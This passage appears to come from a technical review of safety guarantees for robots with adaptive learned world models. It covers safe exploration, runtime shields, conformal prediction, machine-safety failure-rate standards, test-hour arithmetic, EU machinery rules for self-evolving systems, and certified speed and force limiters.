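The first term is the prediction error on the five most recent transitions. The second is the average predicted cost of the planner's last 200 candidate plans, so the model is partly trained to predict that these plans end near the goal. The objective includes this second term because a robot that learns only from its own actions can predict their results accurately and still be wrong about the action that would reach the goal. An optimistic model makes the robot try such actions more often. If one fails, the new data correct the model.

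Across eight simulated settings with changed conditions, the optimistic method raised success by 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model, and *AdaJEPA*, which uses only the prediction error, raised it by 6.9. On TwoRoom, both methods lowered success, by 3.8 and 3.4 points with corrupted images and slightly under unchanged conditions. The conclusion in *AdaJEPA* that adaptation is "safe to apply in-distribution" therefore doesn't hold for every task, and it concerns success rates, not collisions.

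Optimism conflicts with what a safety proof needs. You et al. suggest raising the predicted cost to rule out underestimates, whereas the optimistic method lowers it. Suppose the robot in front of the wall has braked only gently so far, and its data fit any braking strength $b$ between 1.5 and 2.5 equally well. An optimistic model uses 2.5 and predicts that the robot can stop from 2 metres per second in 0.8 metres. A proof has to use 1.5, which gives 1.33 metres. If the true value is 2, a robot that starts braking 0.8 metres from the wall hits it at 0.9 metres per second, and its model is corrected only by the collision.

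Reversing the optimism is not a solution, because it makes the robot worse at its task. In one PushT test, the success rate was 76.0% with optimism, 44.7% with prediction error alone and 32.7% with a mild pessimistic term. On Reacher, the rates were 75.3%, 70.7% and 60.7%.

### Acting safely for every candidate model

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), the robot keeps a list of models that might be correct. It may take only actions that are safe according to every model on the list, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts that model. Each model comes with a computer-checked proof and two tests that run during operation. One checks whether the model permits an action, and the other checks whether the last observed transition fits the model.

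The list for the robot in front of the wall might contain three braking strengths, $b = 1$, 1.5 and 2. At 2 metres per second, the stopping distances are 2, 1.33 and 1 metres, so the robot has to keep 2 metres free. At 2.2 metres from the wall, it brakes fully for 0.2 seconds. The models predict speeds of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 metres per second. The robot measures 1.7, so it discards the first and third models. It is now 1.83 metres from the wall and has to keep only 0.96 metres free, instead of the 1.45 metres the weakest brakes would require.

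The proof of safety assumes that the correct model is on the list. No observation ever contradicts that model, so it stays on the list, and every action the robot takes is safe according to it. The proof also assumes that some action is always safe under all remaining models. Full braking is such an action here, but a robot surrounded by people who might step in any direction may have none.

If the true braking strength is 1.2, the measured speed is 1.76 and contradicts all three models. The published algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so it permits any action once the list is empty. A designer should add a rule that stops the robot when no models remain. Sensor noise can also remove the correct model, unless the models allow for noise. If the robot discards the model with $b = 1.5$ on a dry floor, that model is missing when the floor gets wet. Fulton and Platzer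 restore the full list when a simulated drive moves from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing, but the designer has to know when such a change occurs.

In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the acceleration, Fulton and Platzer's method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method. They translated the tests into Python by hand, so the program that ran was not verified. The proof doesn't depend on the controller that proposes actions, so that controller can have millions of weights. Each candidate model needs its own proof and therefore can't be that large, so Fulton and Platzer use short systems of differential equations as models.

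### One proof with the numbers left open

Three braking strengths cover few of the floors a robot might meet. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, leave the unknown quantity in the proof as a symbol. For the robot in front of the wall, the statement would be that it stays safe if it keeps

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2\,\underline b}$$

and $\underline b$ is no larger than the true braking strength. An engineer proves this once for all values. When the robot later finds a higher $\underline b$, more states count as safe and none stops being safe, so the proof remains valid.

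The robot raises the lower bound $\underline b$ by averaging measurements. Suppose each measurement of the deceleration under full braking has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 100 of them average 1.9. To keep the failure probability to one in ten million, the robot subtracts a margin of 5.2 standard deviations of the average, or about 0.10, which gives a new bound of 1.80. If the robot started with $\underline b = 1$, its required distance at 2 metres per second falls from 2 metres to 1.11.

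Each estimate uses up part of the total failure probability allowed for the run. A total of one in a million allows ten estimates like this one. After that the bound stays fixed, and the robot can continue indefinitely without further risk from estimation. A learned component may choose when to make an estimate and which measurements to combine, but it has no access to their values, and each measurement counts only once. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable measurements and ignore the rest.

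The theorem assumes that the equations have the right form, that the noise is independent with a known distribution, and that the unknown quantity doesn't change over time. It may vary from place to place, like the slope of a railway track, if the engineer knows how quickly it can vary. Feng and colleagues trained controllers in five simulated settings:

| Setting | Crashes in training without a shield | Score without a shield | Score with adaptive bounds | Score with fixed bounds |
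|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Trains on irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Trains on smoother tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No shielded controller crashed during training or testing, and the shield added at most 15% to the computing time. With fixed bounds, the robot at the river never learned to cross, because it couldn't use what its lamp revealed about the bridge.

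This method also works with a controller of any size, but the unknown part must be either a few numbers or a function with known smoothness, and an engineer must be able to write down how it affects safety. Nobody can do that for the individual weights of a large world model.

### Exploring only where the worst case is safe

A robot may never get useful measurements unless it seeks them out. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot can learn its dynamics well enough for the task without leaving the safe region. The method uses a Gaussian process to define the set of all dynamics that are consistent with the data. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and return to a known safe set under all of these dynamics. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state where the predictions are still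 uncertain.

The robot may not reach that state, because its true dynamics are unknown, but it learns something either way. Without feedback or noise, one-step errors of 0.001 can move the corridor robot at most 0.057 from its plan in 20 steps. If it ends up further away, at least one step had an error above 0.001, and the data from that step improve the model. The method resolves the conflict between optimism and caution by using an optimistic model to choose where to go and the whole set of plausible models to decide whether the robot may go there.

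With a chosen probability, the robot stays safe at all times and finishes exploring after a limited number of rounds, with a nearly optimal plan for a finite horizon. The plan is nearly optimal only among behaviours that the robot can reach through other safe ones. If risky ways of driving separate two safe ones, a robot that starts with one may never discover the other.

The proof needs the usual smoothness bound for Gaussian processes, a limit on the noise, and a safe set to start from. Inside this set, the robot must be able to steer from any state to any other, and the dynamics must already be known to within a tolerance. If small deviations grow from step to step, the bound on the exploration time can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

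In simulations of a drone with six state variables and a car with four, the method accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two comparison methods, with error measured relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics. Computing the car's next control sequence took 32 milliseconds on average. Prajapat and colleagues point out that another kind of model would also work if it had a comparable error bound and its uncertainty shrank fast enough with data. Networks with millions of weights currently have no such bound.

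### Recalibrating while the whole network changes

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) lets every layer of a network change and measures the network's recent error. In their April 2026 simulation, a network with 5,553 parameters predicts the aerodynamic forces on a quadcopter. The quadcopter can't measure these forces directly, so the method compares the quadcopter's actual and predicted motion over the last half second. The score $q$ is the largest accumulated difference over any part of that half second.

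To turn $q$ into a limit on the error at each moment, they assume that the error changes by at most $L_d$ per second. If $L_d = 2$ and the error reaches 0.4, it needs at least 0.2 seconds to fall to zero and adds at least $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.2 = 0.04$ to the score. A score of 0.04 therefore rules out any error above 0.4. In general, for small scores, the limit is $\sqrt{2 L_d\, q}$. The controller plans 20 times a second but can check each prediction only half a second later, so it cycles through ten separate thresholds and adjusts each one after hits and misses, much as in adaptive conformal inference.

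The limit held 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter flew through a narrow gap between obstacles. Without adaptation, the limit held 94.0% of the time, but the tube became too wide for the gap. A standard method of estimating disturbances gave a limit that held only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter collided with an obstacle.

The guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. It applies to the average over an infinitely long run, but the flight was planned to last five seconds, or about 100 decisions. A 90% target allows an average of two misses per second. The proof also assumes that the controller always finds a valid plan. The simulated forces include random noise that jumps from one moment to the next, which violates the assumed limit $L_d$.

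Even so, this is the easiest of these methods to apply to a network with millions of weights, because it uses only the network's predictions. It requires measurements of the physical state, but a robot with a camera could compare predicted and observed latent states instead, as Cao and Bansal do with a frozen world model. In the simulated vase task, their filter had the fewest failures of those tested when conditions matched the training data. The comparison becomes unreliable if the encoder also adapts, because an encoder that learned to give every image the same latent state would eliminate prediction errors without making the robot safer.

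## What operational testing and safety standards require

Research guarantees usually give a risk per plan or per run. Machine safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, and the rates they permit are far lower than those in the research guarantees.

### Failures per hour

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens a guard. It defines five performance levels, each with a range of dangerous-failure rates listed in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, assigns these levels to individual functions. The examples below come from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, which describes the 2025 edition.

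| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Default for industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | – |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Emergency stop |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | – |

A protective stop halts the robot when a device such as a light curtain detects a person. Reduced speed means at most 250 millimetres per second. The 2011 edition required level d for all safety functions. Designers may now depart from the defaults if a more thorough risk assessment supports it. The new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, while the old one required only a few.

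Suppose a robot performs one-minute tasks without a break, and its guarantee allows a 5% risk of leaving the tube in each task. The guarantee therefore allows $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ expected failures an hour. The limit for level d is one failure per million hours, which is three million times lower.

The comparison is rough because leaving the tube doesn't always cause a collision, and level d limits how often a safety function fails, not how often someone gets hurt. But if the tube is all that keeps the robot away from people, the two figures are comparable. To meet the level d limit, the risk per task would have to fall to about 1.7 in 100 million. Conformal prediction requires at least 60 million calibration runs, or a million hours of operation, to guarantee a risk that small.

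### Three million hours without a failure

Testing the finished robot requires no model of it at all. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the test must be so long that a robot with that rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda} .$$

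Testing for level d, a rate of one failure in a million hours, takes three million hours without a failure. A single robot would need about 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 running day and night would need four months. Level e takes ten times as long. If the test plan allows one failure, the total for level d rises to 4.7 million hours, and the engineers must not fix the cause of that failure, because the repaired robot is a different system.

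Published experiments are much shorter. The shield in *JEPA-Shield* had no violations in 288 simulated trials. If each trial lasted 25 seconds, that is two hours of operation, which supports a claim of fewer than about 1.5 violations an hour.

### Why a change restarts the count

Test hours count as evidence only for the system that was tested. An engineer can apply them to a new version by arguing that the change can't have raised the failure rate. That is easy to argue for a new coat of paint but not for a retrained world model, since even a different random seed changed the success rate in the experiment by You and colleagues. The count also restarts with a new planner, which may reach errors in the model that the old one never did.

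Frequent updates limit the evidence for each version of the model. If 1,000 robots receive a new model every week, each version collects 168,000 hours. Without a failure, those hours support a failure rate of at most about 1.8 per 100,000 hours, which is level a. A robot that adapts its weights after every step never runs the same model for long. Its engineers can still test the starting weights and the update rule as one system, but the result depends on the robot meeting the same mix of conditions in use.

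A test result also may not hold when a robot moves to a new site. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 hours on wet floors and never on dry ones. It could pass the three-million-hour test at a dry site, but at a site where the floor is wet a tenth of the time, it would fail once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the level d limit.

### Accelerated tests and simulation

Manufacturers of mechanical parts shorten such tests by speeding up wear. If a brake closes 10 times an hour in normal use, a test rig can close it 1,000 times an hour and cover a hundred hours of use in one hour. This assumes that wear depends on the number of closures and not on the brake's age.

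A planner doesn't wear out, so the way to shorten its test is to run only the dangerous situations. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot once every 100 hours. To stay below one failure in a million hours, the robot may fail in at most one in 10,000 of these encounters. Showing that takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. At one minute each, the test lasts 500 hours instead of three million.

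The saving depends on three assumptions:

- the staged encounters resemble real ones;
- people really step in no more than once every 100 hours;
- the robot never fails dangerously in any other situation.

Model exploitation makes the last assumption doubtful. The bad plans that Tian and colleagues found on the Cube task looked mostly ordinary, so an engineer who chose test situations because they looked dangerous could have missed them.

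A thousand copies of a simulator, each running ten times faster than real time, can complete three million simulated hours in 300 real hours. But whenever the physical robot fails, either the simulated robot would have failed in the same situation, or the simulator wrongly showed a safe outcome. The true failure rate is therefore at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate of these simulator errors, and engineers need hours of physical operation to bound the error rate by testing. If they compare the simulator with 1,000 hours of physical operation and find no such error, they can claim fewer than 0.003 errors an hour. That bound is 3,000 times the level d limit, and running the simulation for longer does not lower it.

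Simulator errors can depend on the planner. The graphics fault that Liu, Sun and colleagues found was far more common under one planning configuration than without planning. Engineers therefore can't rely on a shorter comparison that they reuse for every new version. Simulation is still a good way to find failures, because engineers can use simulated failures to decide where to look.

### How ordinary safety functions reach level d

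Engineers calculate a protective stop's failure rate from data about its components rather than testing the stop for 340 years. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives formulas for systems with one channel and for systems with two, in which the second channel can stop the machine if the first fails. The inputs include each component's mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of failures that built-in tests detect, and the share that affects both channels at once.

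As a simplified example, a single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, has about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, just too many for level d. If built-in tests detect 90% of these failures and stop the robot in time, the rate falls to about 0.11 per million hours, which is within level d.

The formulas assume that components fail at random and at a constant rate, but a neural network's prediction errors are repeatable. A network that mispredicts braking on a wet floor will make the same error every time it receives the same input, and so will every copy in the fleet. A second channel with the same network would make that error at the same moment, and a built-in test would find no fault in the computer. The formulas can therefore account for failures of the computer that runs the network, but not for wrong predictions.

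### European rules for learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, new machinery on the European market must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation sets no numerical failure rate, but it bars manufacturers from certifying safety functions themselves if those functions rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, must be involved. The European Union justifies this in the recitals by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and exempts software that cannot learn or evolve.

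The regulation is unclear about networks that are trained before sale and then have their weights frozen. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, an unofficial reading by the certification company Intertek, argues that such a network may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. The European Commission is preparing a guide that should help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. On Intertek's reading, a manufacturer that used a learned safety filter as a robot's safety function would need a notified body even if the filter never changed after training.

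A learned planner that performs no safety function is exempt from this procedure but still subject to the rest of the regulation. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" and prevent any change to settings or rules, including changes during learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer of a robot that updates its world model while it works would have to show that no update can make the robot dangerous.

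The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures. A planned weekly update need not meet this definition, even though it resets the test hours to zero. The manufacturer has to cover such updates in the original risk assessment.

In July 2026 the European Union amended its machinery regulation and its AI Act. Machinery had been subject to both, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

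International guidance is at an early stage. IBF Solutions describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, as the first basis for developing AI-based safety functions. The report covers the properties and risk factors of such systems and the available methods. Because it is a technical report, its guidance is not binding.

### A certified limiter around an uncertified planner

Engineers usually keep the learned planner out of the safety function. They place a simple limiter between the planner and the motors and certify only the limiter. The limiter measures a few quantities, such as speed, force or the distance to the nearest person, and slows or stops the robot when one of them reaches its limit. ISO 10218 describes two common forms: speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

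For separation monitoring, suppose the robot drives at speed $v$ with braking strength $b$, the limiter takes $t_r$ seconds to react, and a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$. The distance at which the robot must begin to stop is

$$S = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} + v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{b}\right) .$$

The first two terms add up to the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks before the robot stops. With $b = 2$, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot driving at 2 metres per second needs almost 3 metres. At the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, it needs 0.4 metres. A real limiter adds a margin for measurement errors.

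Force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. If an arm with an effective mass $m$ hits a body part that yields like a spring of stiffness $k$, all the arm's energy goes into the spring at the moment of greatest force. Setting $\tfrac12 m v^2 = F^2/(2k)$ gives

$$F = v\sqrt{mk} .$$

With a mass of 10 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 500 newtons at 1 metre per second and 125 newtons at the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second. The formula applies to a person who can move away. If the arm clamps a hand against a table, the motors can keep pushing, so the limiter has to restrict motor force as well. ISO 10218 also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge.

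Neither formula depends on the planner, so the limits hold whether the commands come from a good plan, an adversarial one or a random generator. Engineers can retrain the world model every week without recertifying the limiter. They need to reconsider the limiter when the brakes, floor, load or tool changes. For example, if a wet floor reduces $b$ to 1.5, the separation distance at 2 metres per second grows from 3 metres to 3.8. The limiter still needs an error bound, but only for a few quantities that engineers can measure.

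### Spilling, dropping and finishing the task

A limiter can guarantee a property if reliable sensors can measure it and stopping or slowing down always preserves it. This works for speed, contact force, stopping distance and staying inside a marked area. It doesn't work for a two-legged robot mid-stride, which may fall on someone if it stops.

Spilling fails both conditions, because no standard sensor measures how close a cup is to spilling and an emergency stop can cause the spill. When a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the liquid in a cup it is carrying tilts by about 11 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises 0.8 centimetres at the front edge, so a cup filled to 0.5 centimetres below the rim overflows.

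A certified safety function can only partly prevent a robot from dropping its load. The regulation forbids a machine to drop or eject any piece it holds, but allows that the state of the art may not always make this possible. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a normal stop, which should bring the robot to rest without unintentionally releasing its load. A certified function can keep a gripper closed during a stop or a power cut, but whether the grip holds depends on the object's weight, shape and friction, which the planner estimated from camera images when it chose the grasp.

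The ISO standard *Robotics* (2025) covers industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not cover household jobs such as making tea, for which researchers are developing some of these planners.

No limiter can guarantee that the robot finishes its task, since standing still satisfies every limit on speed, force and stopping distance.
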